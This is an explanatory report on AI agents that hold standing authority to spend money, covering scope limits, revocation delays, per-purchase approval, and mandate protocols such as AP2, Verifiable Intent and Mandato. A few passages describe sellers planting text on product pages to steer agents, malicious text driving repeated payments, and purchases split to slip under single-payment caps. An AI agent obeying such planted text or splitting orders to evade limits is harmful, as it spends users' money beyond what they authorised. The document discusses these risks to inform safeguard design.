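# Revocation and scope limits for AI agents with standing authority to spend

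## What standing spending authority is, and how agents come to hold it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as searching shops, filling in forms and placing orders. It has standing spending authority when it may make a series of payments for a person without that person deciding on each one. The person sets the terms once, and the agent may still be buying under them months later.

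People want agents to have standing spending authority for mostly mundane reasons. In Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), an investor event transcript, a company speaker describes putting weekly purchases "on autopilot" so that nobody discovers on laundry day that the detergent has run out. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes an agent that monitors a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane and orders the refill. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) applies a standard economic account of delegation to software, in which people delegate when acting for themselves is costly and then face the problem of monitoring whoever acts for them.

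Suppose a household lets an agent buy its groceries and supplies. The agent may spend up to $400 a month, and at most $50 on any one purchase. Both figures are scope limits, meaning rules on what the agent may spend. A scope limit can also name permitted sellers, a category of goods, a purpose or an end date, though this household has set no end date. The agent can make eight purchases a month at $50 each, or more if they are smaller, and nobody in the household looks at any of them beforehand.

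### The agent picks the payee, the amount and the time

Money already leaves people's accounts without a decision on each payment. The older arrangements differ from an agent's authority in who does the choosing.

| Arrangement | Who picks the payee | Who picks the amount | Who picks the time | When the authority ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing order | User | User | User | On the user's end date, or when the user cancels |
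| Subscription | User, at sign-up | Seller, under its terms | Seller | When the user or the seller cancels |
| One-off delegated purchase | User or agent | Agent, within the user's instruction | Agent | With the purchase |
| Standing spending authority | Agent, within limits | Agent, within limits | Agent | On the user's end date, or when the user revokes |

A one-off delegated purchase can give an agent as much discretion as standing authority does. Davidovic and Tourpe imagine a user who tells an agent to buy the latest book on some topic when it comes out, on any platform, at the best price. The agent may find the seller and the price and decide when to buy, but once it has bought the book, it has no authority left to misuse.

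An agent's freedom to choose also makes its mistakes harder to spot. If a standing order for $50 goes out as $80, the error is obvious. The household agent's payments are supposed to vary from week to week, so a wrong payment looks much like a correct one. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes to focus increasingly on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can produce evidence of it. If the agent spends $46 at a shop the household has never used, nobody in the household chose the shop, amount or day. They agreed to a rule, so the dispute will be about whether the payment falls under it.

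Standing spending authority fits awkwardly with existing law. Davidovic and Tourpe write that most payment regimes require a payment order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. An AI agent may make a payment without a separate instruction, relying on a mandate. This is a recorded authorisation, often digitally signed, that states what the agent may buy or pay and on what conditions.

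A user can still step in on particular payments. *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation*, a piece from The Payments Association, a trade body, distinguishes "Copilot Checkout", where the user confirms the payment, from "Delegated Autopay", where the agent pays within set rules. One agent can work both ways. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for proving who may act for whom, Jane gives her company's purchasing agent a list of approved vendors and limits of $5,000 and $25,000. If the agent proposes a payment too large for it to make alone, Jane can approve it. Her approval covers only that payment, and the limits stay the same. Similarly, the household could approve one $70 delivery without raising its $50 limit.

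### Who can grant, limit, check and revoke

A card payment of this kind normally involves five parties: the user, the seller, the agent provider, the issuer and the card network. The agent provider is the company that runs the AI agent. The issuer is the bank or other firm that provides the user's card or account and approves payments from it. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the seller's bank.

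Somebody has to grant a standing authority, limit it, check payments against it and eventually revoke it. The user has to grant it, but generally does so on a screen designed by one of the companies involved. Several companies can set limits at the same time. An agent provider can make its agent stop and ask the user, an issuer can decline payments over a set amount, and a network can restrict the card number the agent uses.

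Sellers set limits too. In October 2026 Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, due to launch in November. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that customers can cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order, and that the agent never gets the card details. According to eNCA's *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own* (2026), Walmart compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The two are similar in that someone else picks the goods and the cardholder gets the bill. A seller can also refuse to deal with agents, and Amazon blocks outside ones, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

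Checking is harder because different parties hold the facts. The agent provider has the conversation in which the household said what it wanted, the seller has the contents of the basket, and the issuer gets little more than the seller's name, its type of business and a total. Panellists discussed this gap at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company that large US banks own. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

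Revocation is the user's withdrawal of the agent's authority, but each company can cut only the connection it controls. Walmart's profiles will let customers revoke an agent's access, according to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026). But if the agent also holds a card number that works elsewhere, revoking its access at Walmart doesn't stop it from spending at other shops. The revocation delay is the time between the user revoking the agent's authority and the moment no further payment can go through. It depends on which connection the user cut and how far along a payment already was.

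### Authorising a card payment and settling it

"Authorise" unfortunately has two meanings here. A user authorises an agent to spend, and an issuer authorises a particular payment.

Say the household agent orders $46 of groceries by card. The seller's bank sends a request through the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is active, that enough money or credit is available, and that the payment is within the card's limits. It then authorises or declines the payment. Authorisation takes a second or two and moves no money; the issuer only sets $46 aside. Later, often when the order ships, the seller submits the final amount, which may differ a little if the shop replaced an out-of-stock item. The issuer then pays the seller's bank through the network. This step, called settlement, commonly happens a day or more after authorisation.

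So a household that cancels the card in between blocks the next authorisation but may not stop the $46 payment. *Provable Authority* proposes logging authorisation, submission, acknowledgement and settlement as separate events, which at least lets someone work out later how far a payment had got when the user withdrew authority. Davidovic and Tourpe add an earlier layer in which the agent forms an intention to buy. They propose keeping the agent's unpredictable reasoning in that layer and letting fixed rules govern everything after it. They offer this as a design principle and do not suggest that all existing payment systems work that way.

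### Three ways to give an agent access to money

The crudest way to give an agent spending authority is to share the user's own bank login, so that the agent acts as the user. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines the authority that an account holder might properly delegate as revocable, limited in scope and exercised under the user's own identity. But an agent with the user's password can do anything the account lets the user do. The user can set only the limits the bank offers, such as a daily transfer cap, and these also apply to the user's own transactions. The user can't tell the bank to let the agent buy only groceries. To cut the agent off, the user has to change the password and end any open sessions, and a transfer the agent has already scheduled may still go out.

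Banks did not build their security for AI agents. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that an agent cannot supply these in the ordinary sense. Among other fixes, it suggests a token, limited in time and scope, as proof that the user has already passed the check. Some large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, block outside agents from moving customers' money, according to *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026).

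**A stored card or payment token.** A payment token is a substitute card number that a company can restrict or cancel without replacing the card. The user can set many more limits with a card or token. Revolut's *What are card spend controls?* lists the settings on its business cards: limits per transaction and per day, week, month or quarter, and the merchants, countries and period in which spending is permitted. Revolut's *Setting a monthly spending limit* explains that users of its consumer cards can set a monthly limit, above which Revolut declines payments. An issuer that offers both per-transaction and monthly limits could enforce the household's $400 and $50 limits exactly.

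Merchant controls on a card cannot fully enforce a limit such as "groceries and supplies". Card issuers can block whole merchant categories, as Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes, but a category classifies the seller, not the goods. An agent allowed to spend at supermarkets could therefore buy a games console at one.

A user can cut off an agent that holds a token by cancelling the token, and the user's own card will keep working, but if the agent has the real card number, freezing the card also stops the household's other shopping. Several companies avoid this problem by giving the agent its own card. Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate do this for businesses, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), and Wirex (2026) has launched an agent, Navoka, that pays from its own bank account and card within preset limits.

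The user can instead prefund a separate wallet and let the agent spend from it. PayBox, which the crypto payments company MoonPay (2026) launched in July 2026 for users of Claude and ChatGPT, works this way. MoonPay added it to Grok a month later, according to *X’s AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026). In *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*, Roberts (2026) described the agent as "effectively carrying a purse of money". The money sits in a crypto wallet that belongs to the user. MoonPay's launch statement also mentions stored payment cards, but its help page, *PayBox*, lists cards as coming in a future release.

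According to MoonPay's *How agent connections work in PayBox*, the user first creates a profile for one agent and attaches a grant to it. The grant lists the wallets and passwords the agent may use, the operations it may perform, its spending limits and its permitted merchants. It also sets one of three approval modes: the user approves every operation, approves only those above a limit, or lets the agent act alone within the grant. When the agent wants to pay, PayBox checks the request against the grant. If the grant covers the request, PayBox signs and logs the transaction, and the agent never receives the wallet's private key. If the request needs approval, the user gets a notification showing the recipient and the amount. If the user doesn't respond, the request times out and no payment is made.

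Our household could set the limit at $50 and load $400 at the start of each month. The balance then acts as a monthly cap, unless it is topped up automatically. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* recommends combining a funded balance with a cap per period for its own agent wallets, so that spending is contained even if one of the two is misjudged. Circle's *Custom policies* describes a wallet with a default cap of 100 USDC a month, which the user can change. USDC is a digital token that tracks the dollar.

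Revoking one agent in PayBox immediately stops it from making further requests, and a "kill switch" does the same for every agent at once. The user can also move the balance out. But MoonPay's *PayBox FAQs* warns that nobody can reverse a blockchain payment once the wallet has broadcast it, and tells users to protect themselves with approval modes and spending limits. PayBox also gives agents passwords and other stored secrets unaltered, so an agent that has already collected the household's login for a shop still has it after the household revokes the grant. The household has to change that password as well.

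### What can go wrong

The simplest failure is that users forget they have given an agent authority to spend. If a household moves in with relatives and forgets about its agent, the agent keeps ordering. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, reports that users typically grant a standing delegation in advance, and that nothing re-examines its purpose or cumulative effect when later payments go out. MoonPay advises users to review their agents' grants periodically, but this only helps users who remember that they made any.

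An agent can also make an in-limit error, a purchase that meets every recorded limit but is not what the user asked for or wanted. For example, it might buy $48 of cat food for a household with a dog. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives a less obvious business case, in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and the agent finds a cheaper quote from a different one. The purchase would be within the card limit, but nobody approved that seller.

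People can cause similar purchases deliberately by manipulating the agent. For example, a seller might plant text on a product page that steers agents towards its own brand. *SoK* also describes how splitting a purchase can get around a limit on single payments, since three orders of $50 pass where one of $150 would not.

The other two failures occur when the user wants to withdraw the agent's authority. In an obstructed exit, a company makes this slow or confusing, perhaps by hiding the setting or showing the user a series of offers to stay. In late revocation, the user withdraws the authority but a payment still goes through.

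There are five main proposals for governing standing spending authority. The most cautious would have the user approve every purchase, which in effect abolishes standing authority. A second would keep it but have software check each payment against a mandate the user signed in advance, as the Agent Payments Protocol does. A third draws on the law on recurring payments and would give payers rights that no contract can take away, such as the right to stop future payments. A fourth would hold the account owner responsible for what the agent buys, on the grounds that the owner chose the agent and set its limits. The fifth would require companies that earn more the longer the spending continues to send users reminders, let them leave easily and stop charging them when they do.

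## The case for approving every purchase

Under the most cautious proposal, the agent asks before every purchase. It can still search, compare prices and fill the basket, but it can't pay until the user approves.

One argument for approving every purchase is that agents misread instructions. If an agent puts $48 of cat food in the basket for a household with a dog, the scope limits won't stop it, but anyone who looks at the basket will quickly spot the mistake. Fixing it before payment costs nothing, while fixing it afterwards means returning the cat food and waiting for a refund.

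Approval also helps when someone has manipulated the agent. Cross warns that an agent steered by malicious text could pay repeatedly before anyone noticed. If the agent has to ask each time, the attacker has to get every payment past a person.

Approval at the time of purchase is also better evidence of consent than a rule set months ago, because the user agreed to that specific order at that price.

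Perhaps the most attractive feature of approving every purchase is that it leaves little to revoke. Users who are fed up with the agent can stop approving its requests, and those who forget about it pay nothing, because no purchase goes through without their approval.

### How ChatGPT Wallet asks for approval

OpenAI launched a product on 13 November 2026 that works this way. ChatGPT Wallet lets "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents, buy things with the user's card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and for now offers it only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, sets out how a purchase works:

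1. The user adds a card. This happens only once.
2. The agent prepares an order, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card that will pay.
3. The user approves the order with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
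5. The wallet pays the seller with the token, and the charge goes to the user's real card.

The token comes after the approval, so the agent can't pay for an order the user hasn't seen. An agent with a stored card can pay whenever the card's limits allow. The biometric check also avoids the problem Freshfields raised about strong customer authentication, since the user is there to supply the proofs of identity that an agent can't.

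An approved purchase can still fail. A seller's fraud system may flag a legitimate agent purchase and decline or cancel it (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

The record of approval can also count against the user. If someone in the household approves the cat food without noticing the mistake, the seller can point out that this person saw and approved the order. The wallet preserves the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as Constantin's example of a defective item, but cat food that arrives in good condition isn't defective.

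OpenAI requires approval for every purchase for now, but *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time. Users would set limits on spending, purchase categories or time periods and approve purchases within them in advance. OpenAI says it would add stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. One check might then cover months of purchases, and its record would be evidence that the user had agreed to the limits, but not that they had seen any particular order.

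### What the banks have blocked

In October 2026, several large US financial firms said they were restricting outside AI agents. The table draws on *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) and *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026).

| Firm | What it blocks | Its stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents acting inside retail customers' accounts | "Rogue agents", possibly thousands of them, could harm customers and the bank |
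| Citi | Outside agents logging in to customer accounts or making transactions on its digital banking platforms | Protecting customers' accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Some agent access to consumer deposits, while it works out who is liable for payments | A human should approve money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Outside agents logging in as the client, and AI models moving money through its approved connection | Both are too risky for the client and the firm |

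Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, also argued that neither the firm nor the client controls an outside agent, so it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Few clients seem to be trying to use outside agents, though. Wurster told financial advisers that Schwab might see a particular agent attempt to log in 30 to 50 times a week.

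Bank of America comes closest to endorsing approval as a principle. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that a human should authorise a payment before money leaves an account. 凤凰网's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026) also describes the complaint he wants to avoid, in which a customer finds money missing and knows only that an agent moved it. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the bank has emailed customers asking them not to give agents their passwords, and has warned that they could be responsible for the consequences.

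But most of these restrictions go further than requiring approval. If Citi won't let an outside agent make a transaction on its platform, a customer's confirmation makes no difference. Schwab lets some clients trade through AI models over a connection it controls, but doesn't let those models move money. So the banks' behaviour is good evidence that they distrust outside agents, but weaker evidence that they think a customer's approval would solve the problem.

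The banks also differ more in how they treat cards than in how they treat logins. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents from shopping with credit card numbers that customers have given them. Agents are already paying with cards from Bank of America, Citi and Capital One. Stripe completes agents' purchases with one-time virtual cards, which merchants say cost them more to accept. Robinhood, a brokerage, has taken the opposite approach to JPMorgan's. According to Cohen, it announced in May that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval for each one.

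The banks' caution also has a commercial explanation. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that AI assistants could move cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

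A sceptic could therefore see the restrictions as a way to protect cheap deposits. The sceptic's strongest point is that a bank concerned only about consent could let an agent propose a transfer and ask the customer to confirm it, whereas refusing the agent altogether also keeps the deposit at the bank.

Banks probably have both commercial and security motives for these restrictions. Even a bank with no deposits to lose would have good reason to turn away an agent that logs in with a customer's password, and JPMorgan's block on credit card purchases doesn't keep savings in the bank. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and Slok himself argues that losing these deposits would be a problem for the wider financial system, because banks use them to fund loans.

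### "A faster checkout button"

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, thinks that the approval requirement won't last and shouldn't. An agent that needs permission for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent", writes Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

This objection has some force for the household. If it spends its full $400 a month in $20 orders, it has to answer 20 requests. None of them takes long, but the household got an agent so that it could stop thinking about detergent. If everyone is too busy to answer a request for detergent, the household still runs out.

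Approval is even more awkward for agents that work unattended. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gave the example of coding agents that buy extra computing services within limits the user sets. If such an agent needed more computing at three in the morning and a person had to approve each purchase, the work would stop until someone woke up.

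Wagman also describes a case that shows how much a user could miss, in which a family asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that drops checked bags from the fare. Wagman points out that every payment was authorised and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, yet the family didn't get the trip it asked for.

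If the agent had asked for approval, the family might well have noticed the wrong dates on the confirmation screen. They would have been less likely to notice the hotel's distance from the beach or the missing bags, unless the screen highlighted them. A person can only catch errors that the approval request shows, and an agent that has misunderstood what matters to the user may leave out the detail that would reveal the mistake.

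### Approval only for some purchases

Defenders of approval can reply that the agent could buy routine things alone and ask only about purchases that are large, new or irreversible. Wagman supports a version of this, suggesting that a mandate could include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

An approval threshold sets when the agent must stop and ask. The household might require approval for any order above $50, the first order from any new shop, and anything it can't return. The usual $46 grocery order would go through without approval, but a $70 delivery or a $46 order from a new shop would need it. With fewer requests to answer, the household might look at each one more carefully.

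The $48 of cat food would still get through if it came from the usual supermarket and the household could return it. That may be acceptable, since a threshold allows some cheap mistakes in exchange for fewer interruptions. This is a good trade if the household notices the mistakes when the delivery arrives, but a much worse one if small errors go unnoticed for months. The household would also want the agent to ask again once its recent spending reached some total, to guard against split orders.

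Someone also has to enforce the threshold. Cross describes arrangements in which the payment system enforces hard caps outside the agent's instructions and a person reviews anything above a set amount. This works well for amounts and approved sellers, but an issuer generally can't see whether a plane ticket is refundable. A rule about refunds would have to rely on the seller, or on the agent recognising that it needs to ask. If the agent misreads the fare conditions, that mistake may lead it both to choose the wrong ticket and to buy it without asking for approval.

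People seem to want some involvement in larger purchases. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent lines up a $300 purchase. This only modestly supports thresholds, since people who want to choose the payment method may not want to check the goods.

Walmart's Agent Profiles let users approve every order, much as in ChatGPT Wallet, or set a spending cap that gives the agent standing authority to spend at one seller. Cross describes the caps as hard. A hard cap stops an order that exceeds it, whereas an approval threshold sends the order to the user for a decision.

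Walmart can see the basket, so it could in principle ask for approval whenever an agent orders a type of product the household has never bought, and that rule would catch the cat food. Walmart planned to launch the profiles in November, but as of early December 2026 it is unclear whether customers can use them.

Both full approval and spending thresholds depend on whether people read what they approve. Face ID can establish that the user was holding the phone, but not that they looked at the order. If a household approves requests by reflex, an unwanted order of cat food will still go through, and the record will show that someone agreed to buy it.

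## The case for signed limits set in advance

People may stop reading what they approve after an agent has asked them many times. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects most agent purchases to involve a person's approval at first. Forestell imagines an agent asking, "Do you want me to just not check?" after its user has approved a thousand purchases.

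A user who lets an agent spend money relies only on the agent's judgment, unless something else restricts what the agent can buy. Under the second proposal, the user sets and signs the limits once, and software outside the agent checks every payment against them.

With signed limits, a household would need to think carefully about the agent's spending only once. It could choose three shops, set limits of $50 an order and $400 a month, and sign. The software applies those limits to the eightieth order as it did to the first, whereas a person approving each order might well have stopped checking by then. A seller can't raise the limits by fooling the agent.

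The signature lets the other companies check who agreed to the limits and whether anyone has altered them since. Without it, they would have to take the agent's word for what the household allowed.

All this depends heavily on the household making one good decision when it signs the limits. If it taps through the signing screen as carelessly as it might an approval request, those limits will still apply for months.

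### Who does what in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a detailed design for signed limits. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes passkeys and sets sign-in standards. *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also introduced version 0.2, which added support for payments made while the user is away.

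The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its plans for agent standards on 28 April, with members from Mastercard and Visa chairing the payments working group. According to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the group is treating AP2 as a foundation to evaluate and develop further. The rules may therefore change before the standard is finished.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant supplies the basket and checks that the agent may buy it. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and decides whether to release them. The merchant payment processor takes the payment. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves the limits.

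AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text that changes what an agent does, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The trusted surface can't use a language model. Merchants, credential providers and processors can, but they must check mandates with deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

One company can fill several or all of these roles. An agent provider might run the agent, the wallet and the trusted surface. The check would then happen outside the language model but still within the company.

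The agent provider may sign the mandate instead of the user. AP2 lets users sign with a credential from an outside issuer, but it also lets merchants and wallets trust the agent provider to obtain the user's consent and sign with its own key. AP2's sample mandates carry the key label "agent-provider-key-1". A mandate signed by the provider shows that the provider recorded the household's consent, which is weaker evidence than the household's own signature.

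### Open and closed mandates

AP2 divides the user's permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. The credential provider checks the payment mandate, as does any card network involved, so neither needs to see what the agent may buy.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet, such as one bag of a particular dog food from either of two shops. A closed mandate authorises one finished order at one price. A user who is present can review the order and sign the closed mandates directly, much as ChatGPT Wallet users approve each purchase. A user who will be away signs open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones under them.

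Suppose the household's usual dog food is out of stock, and it wants one bag for no more than $48 as soon as either shop has it. In AP2, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the household wants and drafts the two open mandates.
2. The trusted surface displays them. Someone in the household approves them with a fingerprint or similar check, and the trusted surface signs them. The payment mandate includes a hash of the checkout mandate, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Both mandates also name the agent's own key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them.
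3. The household gets on with its day. When a shop restocks, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs it.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the closed one against every condition in the open one. If it passes, the credential provider releases a payment token.
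6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the basket against the household's conditions and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the money. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The shop can also return an error, `unresolved_constraint`, and require the household to confirm the purchase. It might do this if the household had asked for "some dog food" instead of a specific product and the shop couldn't tell whether its basket met the request. A credential provider can do the same. It's unclear how often shops would use this power, since asking for confirmation might lose them the sale, but guessing wrong might lead to a return.

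### What AP2 can limit and what it leaves undefined

An open checkout mandate can restrict the merchants and list the acceptable products and quantities. An open payment mandate can set a minimum and maximum amount, the permitted payees and payment methods, and a date range for payment. For repeated payments, it can also set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. Its sample mandates expire after an hour. Such a short limit suits someone waiting for concert tickets better than someone who wants an agent to buy groceries for six months.

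The rules on repeated payments are the weakest part of AP2 for standing spending authority. A frequency of "monthly" permits one payment a month rather than setting a monthly allowance. The budget is a running total that never resets, and AP2 doesn't specify whether a refund restores any of it. A list of products applies to a single order, so the agent can't buy half the list this week and half the next.

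AP2 also has a rule to stop an agent from buying the same thing twice. After presenting an open mandate, the agent can't present another unless the company checking the first one has rejected it. It's hard to see how an agent could obey this while reusing a payment mandate every week, and the specification contains no explanation. The rule also makes the agent's software, the least trusted participant in AP2, responsible for avoiding overlapping purchases. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject these purchases but don't have to.

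AP2 has no revocation rule. It recommends that the agent let users manage active mandates and that users get notifications. But it defines no message to tell a shop or credential provider that the household has withdrawn a mandate. If the household deletes the mandate in the agent's app but the agent still holds a copy and its key, other companies have no way under AP2 to know that anything has changed until the mandate expires.

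AP2 also has no limit by category and no approval threshold. Developers can define new types of limit, but a company that doesn't recognise one must treat the purchase as failing it. This is the safe choice, but it makes a new limit of little use until enough shops and wallets support it. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants or how one agent might pass its authority to another.

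Google's sample agents use mock payment providers. They show that the messages fit together, but can't show how well mandates work with real shops.

### The household's limits as a mandate

Suppose the household writes down its limits for January to June 2027, this time with an end date. It also wants the agent to ask before each order once the month's spending reaches $300. The table shows the nearest rule in AP2 version 0.2 and who would check it.

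| Field | The household's entry | Nearest AP2 rule | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-purchase cap | $50 | Maximum amount | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Monthly cap | $400 | Total budget, with no monthly reset | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Categories | Groceries and household supplies | None, though the household could list products | Merchant, if there is a product list |
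| Sellers | Two supermarkets and a pharmacy | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Merchant for the checkout mandate, credential provider for the payment mandate |
| End date | 30 June 2027 | Expiry time or latest payment date | Merchant and credential provider for expiry, credential provider for the payment date |
| Approval threshold | Ask before each order once the month's total reaches $300 | None | The agent, unless another company adds a check |

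The monthly cap causes the most trouble, because a single six-month mandate would need a budget of $2,400, and the agent could spend all of it in January on 48 orders of $50. To keep to $400 a month, the household would have to sign a new mandate every month. That's a chore, but the spending stops if the household forgets about the agent. For people who are likely to forget, this may be better than a mandate that renews itself.

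The household could approximate its approval threshold with two systems. It could give the agent an AP2 budget of $300 a month and sign for any further orders directly, while its card issuer enforces the $400 cap on a card that only the agent uses. AP2 alone wouldn't enforce both limits, because purchases the household signs for directly don't count towards the open mandate's budget.

AP2 defines the maximum purchase in cents, so the household's $50 limit should be written as 5000. But one of the specification's examples gives a maximum of "100.50", and its budget example seems to be in dollars. A developer who confused cents with dollars could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

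### How Visa's and Mastercard's controls compare

Visa and OpenAI promised limits much like the household's when they announced their partnership in June 2026. Axios lists spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. eCommerceNews' *Visa to enable OpenAI payments in agentic commerce* (2026) adds merchant categories. Visa says the consumer or business sets these limits, including the thresholds above which the agent needs approval.

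This list includes categories and approval thresholds, two fields that AP2 lacks. But at the time of the announcement, Visa and OpenAI didn't know exactly what users would see, and ChatGPT Wallet still requires approval for every purchase.

Visa's existing rules for business cards suggest how the controls might work. They can restrict purchases by merchant category, location, business hours and how fast spending accumulates. These checks happen outside any agent, but a merchant category rule can't distinguish between products as similar as dog food and cat food.

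Visa also has a developer product for agents, Intelligent Commerce, which records what the customer intended to buy. Bank of America's documentation for it includes mandate fields for a decline threshold, an end time, an identifier and a description. A program can compare a price with the threshold or a date with the end time. The description could say "Groceries for the family", but a person or fairly sophisticated software would have to decide whether a particular basket fits those words.

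*Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google, focuses on proving what the user allowed. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines the user's permission and Verifiable Intent provides the evidence for it. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to FIDO, which has also received AP2.

Verifiable Intent uses three layers of signed credentials when the user is away. A credential provider gives the user a credential that lasts about a year. The user signs limits for the agent that last between 24 hours and 30 days. For each purchase, the agent signs the final details, and that signature is valid for about five minutes. With a 30-day maximum, our household would have to sign at least seven times between January and June. That is less convenient than open-ended authority, but it limits how long a forgotten agent can keep spending.

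Under Mastercard's scheme, software checks the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. A shoe in the wrong size could therefore pass the checks. Yet *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), Mastercard's announcement of the scheme, gives buying "a specific item in the right size" as an example of what people might ask an agent to do. AP2 can do better if the shop uses a separate product ID for each size, as AP2's sample order for a women's size 9 sneaker does.

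Fourez adds that merchants can use the record to judge whether to ask for more confirmation, a looser version of AP2's recall. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, point out that existing limits describe the transaction but not its circumstances, such as whether a venue is open, and propose a new family of limits to cover these.

It's not obvious that many consumers want agents to spend for them yet. Mastercard reports that only one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

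### A formal model of a mandate

Racioppi (2026) gives a more general model in *Mandato*, treating payments as one of many actions an agent might take. Mandato is a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every action before letting it through. Racioppi is still building it and has no test results, so the model is the interesting part for now.

A mandate in this model is a tuple, *M* = (*id*, *P*, *A*, Σ, Γ, *V*, *D*, σ). *P* is the principal, the person or organisation giving the authority, and *A* is the agent. Σ is a set of grants. Γ contains conditions on the circumstances, such as the time of day. *V* is the period of validity, *D* determines whether the agent can pass its authority on, and σ is the principal's signature over all the other fields.

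Each grant has four parts, *g* = (τ, Π, κ, *q*):

- τ is the tool the agent may use, such as one that makes payments.
- Π is a set of parameter constraints, such as a maximum amount or a list of payees.
- κ is the oversight class, which is *auto*, *confirm* or *forbid*.
- *q* is an optional quota, such as a total amount over the mandate's lifetime.

The household might write an *auto* grant for payments up to $50 to its three shops, with a $400 quota, and a *confirm* grant for payments between $50 and $100 to the same shops. It would again renew the mandate each month.

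When the agent tries to pay, Mandato looks for grants whose conditions the payment meets and whose quota it would not exceed. If it finds an *auto* grant, it permits the payment. If it finds only a *confirm* grant, it holds the payment and requests a person's confirmation, showing the clause that triggered the request. Otherwise it denies the payment. For example, it permits a $46 order from a listed supermarket, requests confirmation for a $70 one, and denies a $150 order or any order from an unlisted shop.

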